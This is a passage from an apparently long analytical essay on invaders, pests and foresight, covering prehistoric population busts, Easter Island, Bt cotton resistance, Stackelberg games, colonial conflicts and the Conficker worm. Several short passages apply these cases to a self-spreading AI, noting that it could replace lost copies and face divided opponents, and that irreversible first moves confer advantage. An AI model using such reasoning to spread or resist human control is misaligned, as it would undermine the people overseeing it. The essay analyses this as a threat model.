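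Riris and colleagues left out regions where nobody had reported a downturn, so their data cannot show how often human populations avoided one. The data are most useful for measuring how severe downturns were when they happened.

### Settlers who left no descendants

Some groups of settlers disappeared. Modern humans were living in Europe by about 45,000 years ago, but DNA from two of the earliest, a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia and a man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania, shows that their populations left no detectable descendants among Europeans today. Some later settlers did leave descendants.

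Nobody knows why the earlier groups vanished. Sharp swings in climate or the presence of Neanderthals may have contributed. The groups were also small, and small groups can die out by chance, for example if few girls are born in one generation. Some of the earlier groups' genes might survive at levels too low to detect. These people belonged to our species and presumably could plan about as well as those who came after them.

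Henderson and Pitcairn, in the southeast Pacific, were among the Polynesian islands that Europeans found empty. Henderson is a raised coral island with no good stone for tools, so its people got volcanic rock from Pitcairn. They also got pearl shell from Mangareva, a larger island hundreds of kilometres away. The imports stopped several centuries ago, and both Henderson and Pitcairn later lost their inhabitants. The Henderson islanders might well have foreseen the effects of losing this trade, but they could not make the people of Mangareva keep sailing.

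The Norse settled Greenland in the late tenth century and were gone by some time in the fifteenth. Riris and colleagues note that the settlers adjusted by relying heavily on food from the sea, which protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed to the long-term cooling of the North Atlantic. Other suggested causes of the settlement's end include falling demand for its walrus ivory, a loss of contact with Europe and conflict with the Inuit.

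#### A collapse that probably did not happen

Easter Island is the most famous example of people destroying themselves by using up the resources they depended on. The islanders lost their palm forest, but the evidence that their population crashed before Europeans came has weakened. Crema describes that one team fitted growth models to a curve summed from the island's radiocarbon dates and found support for a collapse caused by environmental decline. In 2021, a team led by Robert DiNapoli allowed for the uncertainty in the dates and found no support for that model. The dates were not enough to tell which of the competing explanations was right.

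Ancient DNA is a more direct test, because after a severe crash people descend from a few survivors and share long stretches of identical DNA. In 2024 a team that included Víctor Moreno-Mayar published the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a severe crash in the 1600s and estimated that the population grew until the 1860s. A slower or smaller decline might not show up in 15 genomes. Also in 2024, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the gardens where islanders grew crops among stones. They estimated that these gardens could have supported about 3,000 people, roughly what early European visitors reported and far below the peak of 10,000 in Brander and Taylor's model.

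If the newer research is right, the people of Easter Island found ways to live without the forest, and their population did not crash until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off many of them and smallpox spread among those who remained. By 1877 only about 110 people lived on the island.

### Diseases that farmers could not have predicted

In 2025 Martin Sikora and colleagues published a search for microbial DNA in the remains of 1,313 people who had lived in Europe and Asia over the past 37,000 years. They found diseases that people catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago onward, and most often about 5,000 years ago. Herding probably helped these diseases spread, since herders lived close to their animals and in larger groups than most hunters.

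This is enemy accumulation in a human population. People had kept livestock for thousands of years before these diseases appear in the DNA record, so herders had no earlier epidemic to learn from. They could not have predicted the danger either, because nobody knew then that invisible organisms could pass from animals to people. DNA decays and older remains are rarer, so the diseases may have begun earlier than the record suggests.

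Plague may have contributed to population collapse among early European farmers. In 2024 Frederik Seersholm and colleagues reported traces of the plague bacterium in at least 17% of 108 people from Scandinavian tombs about 5,000 years old. The disease had spread through one community in three separate waves within about 120 years. Around the same time, communities across northern Europe stopped building large stone tombs, and many farming populations seem to have shrunk.

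Whether plague caused the decline is less clear. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic*, sequenced DNA from 132 people in a tomb at Bury, 50 km north of Paris. People used the tomb in two phases, separated by a gap that began around 3000 BC, and the researchers found no close relatives between the phases. Most of the later group's ancestry came from Iberia, and simulations ruled out that it descended entirely from the earlier group. Pollen also suggests that the forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it might if people had abandoned their fields.

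The earlier part of the tomb held an unusually large number of young people, which could mean an epidemic, a famine, a war, or just a fast-growing population. Only three of the 74 people sequenced from that phase (4%) had detectable plague, compared with 28% at one Swedish site, and the infected people did not belong to the last generations of their families. But if an epidemic had killed most of a community, there might have been nobody left to bury the dead in the usual way. Seersholm and colleagues think disease and environmental damage may have weakened the population together. They suggest that other groups then moved into the emptied land, much as quagga mussels replace zebra mussels.

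Enemy release can eventually lead to great harm, as it did in the Americas. The first settlers left some diseases behind in the Old World, where others appeared only after they had gone. Their descendants therefore had little immunity more than 14,000 years later, when Europeans brought smallpox and measles after 1492. Disease, war and forced labour caused a catastrophic fall in population over the following centuries, by some estimates of about 90%.

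### What foresight could have changed

Sorting these declines by cause requires some guesswork, and several probably had more than one.

| Decline | Likeliest cause | Could people have seen it coming? |
|---|---|---|
| South America, after the first peak | Resources: loss of large game | Perhaps, but no single band gained by holding back |
| South America, 8,600 to 6,000 years ago | Climate: erratic rainfall | Probably not |
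| Early farming regions of Europe | Disputed: worn-out soil, climate or war | In part |
| Northwest Europe, about 3000 BC | Disputed: disease, perhaps with damaged land | Not the disease |
| Henderson and Pitcairn | Resources: loss of trade | In part, but they did not control the voyages |
| Norse Greenland | Climate, with loss of trade and perhaps conflict | Not over centuries |
| The Americas after 1492 | Disease and human enemies | No |
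| Easter Island in the 1860s | Human enemies, then disease | No |

The earliest Europeans are missing because nobody can yet say what ended their settlements.

In most of these cases, people either could not have predicted the danger or could have done little about it. A planner today who knew about germs, soil chemistry and climate, or an AI system trained on human writing, could anticipate much more than they did. But either might still face a threat that nobody had described, as the first herders did.

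The strongest examples of human enemies are Easter Island and the Americas, where the attackers came from societies the victims had never dealt with. Local people have also driven out would-be colonists.

### Villages, regions and the species

Some individual settlements founded by human colonists collapsed. Greenland and Henderson are clear examples, and archaeologists have found many smaller sites that people left for good.

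The claim that settlers avoided collapse also fails for some regions, though how badly is uncertain. Other people largely replaced the farmers of the Paris Basin and Scandinavia, and DNA evidence supports this independently of radiocarbon counts. In South America, the population clearly stopped growing at its early rate, but it is uncertain whether it then crashed. Nobody has shown that a continent's first settlers disappeared entirely after establishing themselves across it, except perhaps in Europe.

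Humans as a species have avoided collapse for at least the past 70,000 years, since no known bust in that time has brought the total number of people close to zero. But this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because only members of a surviving species can ask why their species survived.

Because of survivorship bias, we cannot judge from our own survival how risky our spread was. Suppose 1,000 species on different planets learn to plan and begin to spread, and 990 of them die out. The other ten will find no extinction in their own histories and may conclude that planning protects a species. Their histories would look just as reassuring if all 1,000 had survived. Neanderthals also made tools and hunted cooperatively, and they survive only as a small share of the DNA of people alive today.

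This bias affects regional busts less, because people elsewhere survive to dig up the remains. Regional busts are therefore a better guide to how well foresight works, although researchers can easily miss a small group that vanished early and left few traces.

Humans probably lasted partly because they lived in many places. Suppose ten separate populations each have a 30% chance of dying out in a given century. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten die out that century is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Survivors can then resettle the empty places. This requires no foresight, and any other invader that had spread widely would be protected in the same way.

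Having separate populations offers less protection when one cause can reach all of them at once. Trade and travel helped diseases spread between human communities that had once been separate. Flaws shared by the copies of a self-spreading AI could likewise affect them all at once.

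## Whether farmers have stayed ahead of their pests

Crops are even more exposed than people to a shared cause of collapse. Farmers often plant one variety across a whole region, so a disease that can kill one plant can kill nearly all of them. A crop and its growers together fit the definition of an invader, because people have carried wheat, potatoes and cotton to new places and planted them over huge areas. Pests and diseases then accumulate, as they did on harrowbell, the imaginary plant that left its rust fungus behind and later met it again. Crops are a good test of foresight because growers can predict what a pest will do next, while harrowbell could only evolve.

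### Why resistant varieties stop working

Breeders often protect a crop with a single gene that lets the plant detect one disease, usually by recognising a protein that the disease organism makes. Now and then a mutation alters that protein, so the plant no longer detects the infection. The more farmers grow the variety, the further the mutant strain spreads.

If a rust-resistant wheat covers 10% of a region's fields, ordinary rust can grow on the other 90%. A mutant that can infect the resistant wheat can grow on all of them, so it has about 11% more room. If the resistant wheat covers 90% of the fields, the mutant has ten times as much room. But the mutation may also remove a protein that was useful to the rust. If that loss reduces the mutant's spore production by 15%, the mutant loses ground to ordinary rust at 10% coverage (1.11 × 0.85 = 0.94) and takes over at 90% (10 × 0.85 = 8.5).

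A resistant variety does well, farmers plant it widely, a strain that overcomes its resistance spreads, and the variety fails. Breeders then release a new one. Plant scientists call this the boom-and-bust cycle of varieties. Cotton in Pakistan has gone through it with cotton leaf curl, a viral disease. *Dominance of Cotton leaf curl Multan virus-Rajasthan strain associated with third epidemic* reports that the disease disappeared after farmers adopted resistant varieties, but that a more virulent strain overcame their resistance in 2001. Punjab province has had three major epidemics in three decades. Breeders who expect the cycle can have a replacement ready, which shortens a bust but does not prevent it.

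#### Potatoes in 1845 and maize in 1970

The potato reached Europe from South America in the late sixteenth century without its worst disease, late blight, and grew free of it for more than 250 years. By the 1840s millions of Irish people ate little else. They mostly grew one variety, the Lumper, from pieces of the previous year's tubers, so the plants were nearly identical genetically. Blight arrived in 1845 and destroyed between a third and a half of that year's crop, then about three-quarters of the next year's. Out of a population of about 8.5 million, about a million people died of hunger and disease, and at least another million emigrated. Government policy made the famine worse. The island of Ireland still has fewer people than it had in 1841.

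Irish farmers could hardly have planned for the blight, since most scientists of the time thought the rot caused the mould on the leaves, not the reverse. American maize growers had more warning. Seed companies had produced hybrid seed by removing the male flowers from one of the parent plants by hand, until they adopted an inherited trait that made its pollen sterile. Researchers in the Philippines reported in 1961 that maize with this trait was unusually susceptible to a leaf fungus, but American companies kept using it. By 1970 about 85% of American maize carried the trait, which made it vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. The epidemic destroyed about 15% of that year's crop, worth roughly a billion dollars. Companies then quickly went back to ordinary seed, and with help from drier weather the bust lasted a single season.

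### One pest in three countries

Bt cotton carries genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make it produce proteins poisonous to certain caterpillars. It works well against the pink bollworm, whose caterpillars live inside cotton bolls, where sprays and predators rarely reach them. The United States, China and India have all grown it against this insect for decades, with very different results. Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, examined whether the insects' genes could explain the difference.

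#### How a refuge slows resistance

A refuge is a patch of ordinary cotton that farmers plant so that some bollworms survive. Farmers do this because of how bollworms inherit resistance. Each bollworm carries two copies of the relevant gene, one from each parent, and usually survives on Bt cotton only if both copies are the resistant form.

Suppose 1% of the gene copies in a population are resistant. Only one caterpillar in 10,000 then has two resistant copies. If every field grows Bt cotton, only those caterpillars survive, so they mate with one another and all their offspring are resistant. If there is a refuge, survivors from the Bt fields mostly mate with the many ordinary moths from the refuge, and their offspring carry one resistant copy and die on Bt cotton.

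If f is the share of the bollworms that grow up in the refuge and q is the share of resistant copies, the share in the next generation is

q′ = (f q + (1 − f) q²) / (f + (1 − f) q²).

With a 5% refuge, q rises from 1% to more than half in 9 generations, compared with 30 generations for a 20% refuge. According to *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China*, pink bollworms have three or four generations a year in the Yangtze basin. At that rate, q would pass half in about two or three years with the smaller refuge and eight to ten with the larger one. The formula assumes that moths from both kinds of field mate freely and that resistance does not reduce the insect's fitness.

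Resistant caterpillars survive less well than others on ordinary cotton, so a large enough refuge can reverse the spread of resistance. Suppose that, compared with ordinary caterpillars on ordinary cotton, resistant ones survive half as well there and a tenth as well on Bt cotton, which kills all the others. If 13% of the cotton is ordinary, the resistant insects' average relative survival is 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.1 = 0.152, against 0.13 for the rest, and resistance spreads. If 25% is ordinary, the figures are 0.2 and 0.25, and resistance declines.

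#### What each country did

In Arizona, regulators required refuges from the start, and most growers planted them. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports a minimum of 5% of each Bt field and compliance of 70 to 100%, depending on the region. Ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's crop every year from 1996 to 2005, well above the minimum. Bt cotton therefore still worked when the authorities decided to eradicate the pink bollworm. From 2006 Arizona farmers could plant Bt cotton without refuges, while the eradication programme released huge numbers of sterile moths. A rare resistant survivor would probably mate with a sterile moth and leave no offspring. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the country's cotton-growing areas free of the pest.

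China required no refuges. Wan, Huang and colleagues found that Bt cotton rose from 9% to 94% of the cotton area in the Yangtze valley between 2000 and 2010. The number of bollworm caterpillars on the remaining ordinary cotton fell by 95%, and farmers sprayed 69% less against them. Between 2008 and 2010, laboratory tests began to detect resistance. Farmers then started buying second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, which produces about one ordinary plant for every three Bt plants. By 2015 the insects were susceptible again, and they remained so at least until 2017. *Mutation in the Cadherin Gene Is a Key Factor for Pink Bollworm* reports that most resistant copies of the gene in the wild were in insects that carried only one, the situation in which refuges work best.

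The Chinese farmers bought the mixed seed because it was cheaper and yielded more, not to prevent resistance. Fabrick and colleagues call the effect on resistance serendipitous.

To slow resistance, India's government required farmers to plant at least 20% ordinary cotton, but most ignored the rule. Researchers found resistance in insects collected in Gujarat in 2008, six years after legal planting of Bt cotton began. Seed companies had introduced cotton with a second toxin in 2006, and by 2015 resistance to the two-toxin cotton was widespread too. Yan, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, warn that combining toxins can backfire when one of them is already failing, because the crop then depends on the other alone.

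| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge rule | Required until the eradication programme | None | At least 20% |
| Ordinary cotton | Over 25% in Arizona, 1996–2005 | About 13% in the Yangtze valley, 2007–09, then more through mixed seed | About 6% in 2019 |
| Toxins in the crop | One, later two | One | One, then two from 2006 |
| Result | Eradication | Early resistance, then reversal | Widespread resistance to both toxins |

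The three countries also differ in climate, seed and wealth, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But a lack of genetic variety in the American and Chinese insects can't explain the results, even though the pink bollworm probably originated in or near India and reached the other two countries later. Fabrick and colleagues found that resistant strains bred in the laboratory from American and Chinese insects had mutations in the same two genes as resistant insects in India's fields. Farm size alone can't explain the results either, since China's cotton growers also farm small plots.

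Fabrick and colleagues conclude that management made the difference. That is not quite the same as foresight, since officials in both the United States and India predicted resistance and wrote rules to delay it. Indian farmers had little reason to follow the rules, because a farmer who plants a refuge loses some of the harvest, while everyone nearby benefits. A single islander who stopped cutting palms would have faced the same problem.

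#### How much India lost

India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare reported that the 2022–23 cotton crop was 4.8 million bales below the 2019–20 peak of 36 million, and attributed about 1.3 million of the loss to pink bollworm. That is under 4% of the peak crop, far from a collapse. IANS's *India's cotton output moderates to 290.91 lakh bales in FY26* (2026) reports that production fell from 35.2 million bales in 2020–21 to 29.1 million in 2025–26, while yields stayed between 428 and 451 kg per hectare. Most of the decline therefore came from farmers planting less cotton, and pests were probably one of several reasons.

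Indian farmers have faced a resistant pest before. Down To Earth's *Farmers say the pest has grown to become worse than the American* describes how another caterpillar, the American bollworm, became resistant to three groups of insecticides and caused heavy losses from 1985 to 2002. Bt cotton ended those losses. Now ICAR, India's agricultural research council, has licensed a new toxin against resistant pink bollworms.

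Some farmers have not waited for approval. Jha (2026), in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*, reports that a study backed by the seed industry found rising demand in Rajasthan for illegal Bollgard III seed to fight pink bollworm. According to Fabrick and colleagues, the extra toxin in that seed, Vip3A, is not highly effective against pink bollworm, so the seed is unlikely to solve these farmers' problem.

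Other pests have also taken the place of those that Bt cotton controlled. *Validation of integrated pest management module for major pests of Bt cotton* (Acharya, Birah and colleagues) describes growing damage from sap-sucking jassids as well as pink bollworm in the north-west, and excessive reliance on sprays. *Investigating the second whitefly population outbreak within a decade* (Kumar, Sain and colleagues, 2024) examines an outbreak in the same region of whitefly, another pest that Bt cotton does not kill.

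### Pesticides and the next rust

An entomologist asked in 1914 whether insects could become resistant to sprays. Researchers have since recorded resistance to at least one pesticide in more than 600 species of insects and mites, and to weedkillers in more than 250 species of weeds. Resistance can build up quickly. *Baseline susceptibility of an A1 quarantine pest* describes tomato pinworms from Pakistan that were already 38 times as hard to kill as susceptible ones, and 520 times as hard after up to 13 generations of further selection.

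Bt crops give a rough idea of how often growers keep a defence working. Over the first 25 years, researchers tracked 73 combinations of a pest, a country and a toxin. In 26 of them, the pest evolved enough resistance to make the crop noticeably less effective, up from three in 2005. In another 17, the insects became less susceptible, but the crop still worked. Susceptibility did not decline in the remaining 30, though resistance may just be taking longer to appear.

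Wheat breeders have tried to prepare for a disease before it arrives. In 1998 researchers in Uganda found a strain of stem rust, later named Ug99, that overcame a gene protecting much of the world's wheat. Most varieties turned out to be vulnerable. The breeder Norman Borlaug raised the alarm, and an international programme began testing hundreds of thousands of wheat lines in Kenya and Ethiopia, where the strain already occurred. Countries that Ug99 had not reached could then plant resistant wheat in advance. This is foresight in the strict sense, although the breeders knew what to prepare for only because the rust had already done harm in Africa.

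Ethiopia also shows how such preparation can fail. Its farmers widely planted Digalu, a variety that resisted Ug99. In 2013 a different strain of stem rust attacked Digalu and destroyed nearly the whole crop in the worst-hit fields.

To reduce the risk of such surprises, breeders put several resistance genes into one variety. Suppose one rust spore in a million carries a mutation that defeats a given gene, and a field releases ten billion spores. About 10,000 of them could infect a variety with one such gene. If a variety has two, a spore needs both mutations, and the chance that any of the ten billion has them is about 1%. This protection depends on cooperation, as refuges do. If farmers nearby grow a variety with only one of the genes, the rust can defeat the genes one at a time, and the advantage disappears.

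### A planner against an evolving population

A branch of game theory named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studies contests between someone who plans and a population that only evolves. In 1934, Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond. In *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023), the leader, who moves first, is a planner such as a farmer, a fisheries manager or a doctor. The followers are the pests, fish or cancer cells, which adapt only to what the leader has already done.

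The leader chooses m, the strength of the treatment. The followers have a population size x and a trait u, for example how well they resist a pesticide. The function G(v, u, x, m) gives the growth rate of an individual with trait v in a population where the others have trait u. The population then changes according to

dx/dt = x × G, with v = u

du/dt = σ × ∂G/∂v, with v = u.

In the first equation, the population grows when G is positive. In the second, the trait shifts in whichever direction would let an individual grow faster, at a speed set by σ. Together they describe blind adaptation. The leader tries to maximise an objective Q(m, u, x), such as profit or a patient's wellbeing, and can do so with different amounts of foresight:

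- No anticipation: the leader applies the greatest possible force and ignores how the followers will change.
- Anticipating numbers: the leader predicts how the population will shrink or grow but takes its trait as given. As the trait evolves, the leader adjusts, until neither side can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
- Anticipating evolution: the leader also predicts which trait each level of treatment will produce, and picks the level with the best final result. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

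A leader who anticipates evolution as well as population size can never end up worse off at equilibrium than one who anticipates only population size, since the first could always choose the same treatment as the second. Anticipating evolution gives no advantage if the treatment does not affect which trait evolves. In one fishing model, the fish keep a trait that makes them easy to catch as long as the fleet's effort stays below a threshold. Above it, they evolve into two types that are both harder to catch. A manager who anticipates only population size may exceed the threshold, while one who also anticipates evolution fishes right up to it.

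Constant treatment at maximum strength often does worst because it removes the susceptible individuals that hold back resistant ones. In a cotton field, susceptible moths dilute resistance by mating with resistant ones. In a tumour, cells that a drug can kill compete with those that it can't. Heavy treatment leaves the resistant individuals with no competition and makes even a small increase in resistance a large advantage.

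#### Three ways of treating a tumour

Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*, apply this to a cancer that doctors cannot cure but may be able to keep at a tolerable size. The tumour contains sensitive cells, which never evolve, and resistant cells, whose resistance v can rise. The drug kills cells at a rate

m / (2 + 10v),

where m runs from 0 to the maximum tolerable dose of 1. Resistance slows growth, so a cell's fastest possible growth rate is 0.45 × e^(−0.8v). At full dose, a cell with no resistance dies at a rate of 0.5, faster than it can ever multiply. The resistant cells evolve to v = 0.92, where the drug kills them at only 0.09, though their top growth rate has fallen to about 0.21.

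The doctor's objective starts at 1 and loses points for the size of the tumour, the resistance of its cells and the toxicity of the dose:

Q = 1 − 0.5 (x/K)² − 0.25 u² − 0.25 m².

Here K is the largest size the tumour could reach, u is the resistance of the resistant cells, and the disease counts as progressing if x exceeds 70% of K. Solving the equations gives these outcomes:

| What the doctor anticipates | Dose | Resistance | Tumour size (share of K) | Score |
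|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.92 | 54% | 0.391 |
| Numbers | 0.72 | 0.89 | 66% | 0.453 |
| Numbers and evolution | 0.66 | 0.87 | 70% | 0.457 |

Most of the improvement comes from anticipating cell numbers. Anticipating evolution as well adds less than 1% to the score and brings the tumour to the edge of progression, so a small error in predicting the cells' response could let the disease advance. Salvioli and colleagues reply that the doctor could then raise the dose slightly.

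The full dose gives the smallest tumour but the worst score, because the objective counts toxicity and resistance as harms in themselves. A farmer who cared only about having fewer insects next year, and not about the cost of spraying or whether the spray would still work later, might reasonably prefer the maximum dose. The case for restraint therefore depends on the planner's goals as well as the planner's foresight.

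Evidence from patients is more encouraging. In a small trial for advanced prostate cancer, doctors stopped giving a drug once a blood marker of tumour size had halved, and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. This simple rule did not require them to calculate an equilibrium. The disease took a median of about 30 months to progress, compared with about 14 under standard treatment. It eventually progressed in 12 of the 16 patients, and the other four were still cycling on and off the drug after six years. A trial with nearly 200 patients is now testing the method.

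The theory requires the leader to anticipate how a population will evolve, but Stein and colleagues note that managers often don't know which trait will evolve or how fast, and can't yet measure the population's mix of traits well. A treatment may also have several stable outcomes. Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, considers only responses that a rare mutant could not displace, and distinguishes an optimistic leader, who assumes the best of these will occur, from a pessimistic one, who prepares for the worst. The Ethiopian farmers who relied on Digalu were in effect optimistic, because Digalu protected them against the strain they expected but not against others that might replace it.

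The basic theory also assumes one leader, which fits a doctor better than a farming district. When millions of farmers choose their own seed, each can gain from using more force than the best common plan allows, and India's cotton fields were much closer to this situation. Eradication is an exception to the general advice, because pests that are gone cannot evolve. The American cotton programme used maximum force only after ten years of restraint had kept the toxin effective, and it added sterile moths to deal with survivors.

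### Ants that farm without planning

A group of ants in the Americas has farmed fungus for food for about 66 million years, according to dates that Ted Schultz and colleagues published in 2024. Leafcutter ants, the best known of them, bring cut leaves to underground gardens where they grow one nearly uniform crop. This uniformity should make the gardens very vulnerable, and a parasitic mould, *Escovopsis*, does attack them.

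The ants weed out infected pieces, groom the fungus and carry waste away from the garden. In 1999 Cameron Currie and colleagues reported that a white coating on the ants' bodies consists of bacteria that make a chemical harmful to the mould. Because the bacteria are alive, the chemical they make can change as the mould evolves, whereas a farmer's spray stays the same until a chemist changes it.

The ants' defences against mould evolved without foresight, and the gardens we see today belong to the colonies that survived. Many colonies still fail. Ants have farmed for thousands of times longer than humans, who began less than 12,000 years ago, so foresight is clearly not necessary for staying in a contest with pests. Foresight may help a farmer respond faster, since Bt cotton took years to develop, while the ants' defences evolved over very many generations. But human farmers have also changed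 their crops and planting far faster than ants ever did, which has created new openings for pests.

### A contest that farmers are winning without ending

Crop losses have not become small and stayed small, as we would expect if farmers had escaped their enemies. In 2019 Serge Savary and colleagues, drawing on a survey of crop health experts, estimated that the world loses about 22% of its wheat, 23% of its maize and 30% of its rice to pests and diseases. *The next farm reform must protect India's harvest* (Aggarwal 2026) cites official estimates that India loses 10 to 35%, depending on the crop and season, with weeds included. In the United States, David Pimentel estimated that the share of crops lost to insects rose from about 7% in the 1940s to 13% by the 1980s, while insecticide use grew about tenfold. Farmers in many places had also stopped rotating their crops, which helped the insects.

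But total harvests have kept growing. The world's grain harvest more than tripled between 1961 and the early 2020s, while the population grew about two and a half times. Aggarwal gives India's estimated food grain harvest for 2025–26 as a record 376.56 million tonnes, even as its cotton growers struggled with resistant bollworms. Fertiliser, irrigation and higher-yielding varieties explain much of this growth, so it does not measure success against pests alone. Crops can lose a large share of each generation and still spread, as zebra mussels do in the Hudson River.

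The evidence fits a continuing contest between farmers and pests, with local busts amid overall growth, much better than it fits escape. Those busts can be disastrous for people who depend on one crop, as they were in Ireland and perhaps among some of Europe's early farmers. The best-documented busts since the Irish famine seem to have been milder, and foresight is only part of the reason. American farmers in 1970 could switch seed within a year, and Indian cotton growers can plant something else or buy food from elsewhere, options the Irish poor did not have.

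Farmers also have to work constantly to keep their lead. If breeders stopped releasing new varieties and chemists stopped finding new toxins, existing defences would stop working one by one. Foresight has delayed this longest where growers agreed to use a defence sparingly. The pests in those cases could evolve resistance to the defence, but they could not study it or predict what the growers would try next.

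## What foresight is worth when the enemy also has it

An invader may gain much less from foresight if its opponents also look ahead. Mammoths, potato blight and pink bollworms could not predict what people would try next, but people can work out a good deal about what an AI system might try.

### A raider and two ports

Suppose a raider can land at either of two ports, and the defender can guard only one. Northport holds 10 units of goods and Southport holds 6. The raider takes everything from an unguarded port and nothing from a guarded one.

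| What the raider takes | Garrison in Northport | Garrison in Southport |
|---|---|---|
| Raid on Northport | 0 | 10 |
| Raid on Southport | 6 | 0 |

A defender who only reacts moves the garrison to whichever port the raider hit last. The raider notices and switches ports every time, taking 10, then 6, then 10 again, for an average of 8 per raid.

A defender who thinks ahead is harder to exploit. Northport is the obvious target, so the defender guards it. The raider expects this and heads for Southport, but the defender expects that too. When neither can out-guess the other, each does best to choose at random, with odds that leave the opponent nothing to exploit. If the defender guards Northport with probability q, a raid there brings in 10(1 − q) on average, and a raid on Southport brings in 6q. The two are equal when

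10(1 − q) = 6q,

which gives q = 0.625. The raider then averages 3.75 wherever it lands, less than half of what it took from the defender who only reacted. If the defender could read the raider's plans, the raider would get nothing.

Suppose mounting each raid takes 4 from the raider's payoff. The raider then nets 4 per raid against a defender who reacts, but loses 0.25 against one who predicts as well as it does, so a raider with foresight would stay at home. Its earlier advantage came entirely from the defender's slowness. The planner in a Stackelberg evolutionary game has the same kind of advantage over pests and tumour cells.

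Moving first is still an advantage when nobody can reverse the move. A raider that took and fortified Northport would keep the port no matter how well the defender predicted later raids.

### Colonists against people who could plan

Around 1000, Norse sailors from Greenland reached a land they called Vinland, in what is now eastern Canada. At L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, archaeologists have found a Norse camp with room for 70 to 90 people, and tree rings show somebody cut wood there in 1021. Two Icelandic sagas describe an expedition under Thorfinn Karlsefni, who forbade his men to trade weapons to the local people. According to one saga, after fighting that killed people on both sides, the settlers decided the land was good but its inhabitants would always threaten them, and they went home.

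Karlsefni's foresight led his people to give up, which spared them a worse defeat. Greenland had perhaps a few hundred Norse settlers at the time, so it could not have sent many replacements. The sagas date from about two centuries after the events, though, and archaeologists have found no sign of fighting at the camp. The distance from Greenland may have been reason enough to leave.

Some later colonies failed against people who had studied them. In 1561 Spanish sailors took a young man named Paquiquineo from the Chesapeake Bay. He spent about nine years in Spain, Mexico and Cuba, and in 1570 he guided a party of Jesuits back to his homeland to found a mission without soldiers. He left them soon after they arrived, and the next February he led an attack that killed everyone in the party except a boy. Nobody knows whether he had planned this from the start, but he would have known how few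 they were and how long a rescue would take. Spain sent a punitive expedition and then gave up on settling the bay.

Attacking first did not save the English colony on Roanoke Island. Its governor, Ralph Lane, came to believe that the local leader, Wingina, planned to cut off the colony's food and then attack it with allies. In June 1586 Lane struck first and killed him. Lane's roughly one hundred men had depended on Wingina's people for food, and within weeks they sailed home with Francis Drake. The only account of the plot comes from Lane, who had a motive to justify the killing.

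Jamestown nearly ended the same way. In the winter of 1609–10 Powhatan, who led an alliance of Virginia peoples, cut the fort off from food, and only about 60 of the several hundred settlers were alive in the spring. They abandoned the fort in June but met a relief fleet on their way down the river. The Virginia Company sent at least 6,000 people to the colony by 1624, and a count in 1625 found about 1,200 living there. Powhatan's plan worked against the people in the fort, but he could not stop ships from leaving England, and the colony, like the mussels of the Hudson River, lasted because newcomers replaced the dead.

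Disease, which cannot plan, did the most to keep Europeans out of tropical West Africa. For centuries they mostly kept to forts and trading posts on the coast. By the historian Philip Curtin's figures, British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1819 and 1836 died at a rate of about 483 per thousand a year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever, compared with about 15 per thousand at home. Adults who had grown up in the region had gained some protection by surviving infections in childhood.

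In 1854 the naval doctor William Baikie took a steamer up the Niger, gave his crew quinine before they fell ill, and lost nobody to fever. He was acting on a prediction, although nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried malaria. After 1880, European armies used quinine, steamboats and machine guns to conquer most of Africa's interior. Ethiopia was an exception. Its emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles, some from Italy, and in 1896 his army used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa.

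#### Why some conquests succeeded

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica, who ruled from the city of Tenochtitlan, could plan as well as he could, and in 1520 they drove him out and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city a year later with the help of tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Mexica. By then smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including their new ruler. Pizarro likewise benefited from a civil war and epidemics in Peru.

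The English who settled at Plymouth in 1620 built on the site of a village that an epidemic had emptied a few years before. Ousamequin, the Wampanoag leader, allied with them because the same epidemic had left his people exposed to the neighbouring Narragansett. That was a sensible response to the threat he could see. But the settlers multiplied, and 55 years later they crushed the Wampanoag in a war against his son.

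The successful invaders do not seem to have foreseen more than the ones who failed. Cortés and the Plymouth settlers found allies who feared a neighbour more than the newcomers, and disease killed their opponents more often than it killed the invaders. Jamestown had a steady supply of new settlers. These are a few famous cases, recorded mostly by the invaders, so they cannot show how often each factor decides the outcome.

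A spreading AI might have some of the same advantages. It could replace lost copies easily, and its opponents would be companies and governments that often distrust one another.

### A worm with planners on both sides

Conficker, a worm that copied itself between Windows machines, appeared in November 2008. About a month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, but many owners had not installed it, and within months the worm was on millions of machines.

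The operators needed a way to send the worm new instructions. Defenders could have shut down a fixed address, so each infected machine generated a new list of 250 addresses every day and checked them. The operators had to register only one. Researchers worked out the method, calculated future lists and began registering the addresses before the operators could. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, formed a coalition that became the Conficker Working Group.

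Within weeks the operators released a version that would produce 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 national domains. Blocking them required cooperation from registries around the world, and the coalition secured most of that cooperation in about three weeks. The change also slowed the operators down. Each machine checked only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so it had a 1% daily chance of reaching any given one. If the operators registered one address every day, only about a quarter of the machines would have received new instructions after a month (1 − 0.99^30 = 26%).

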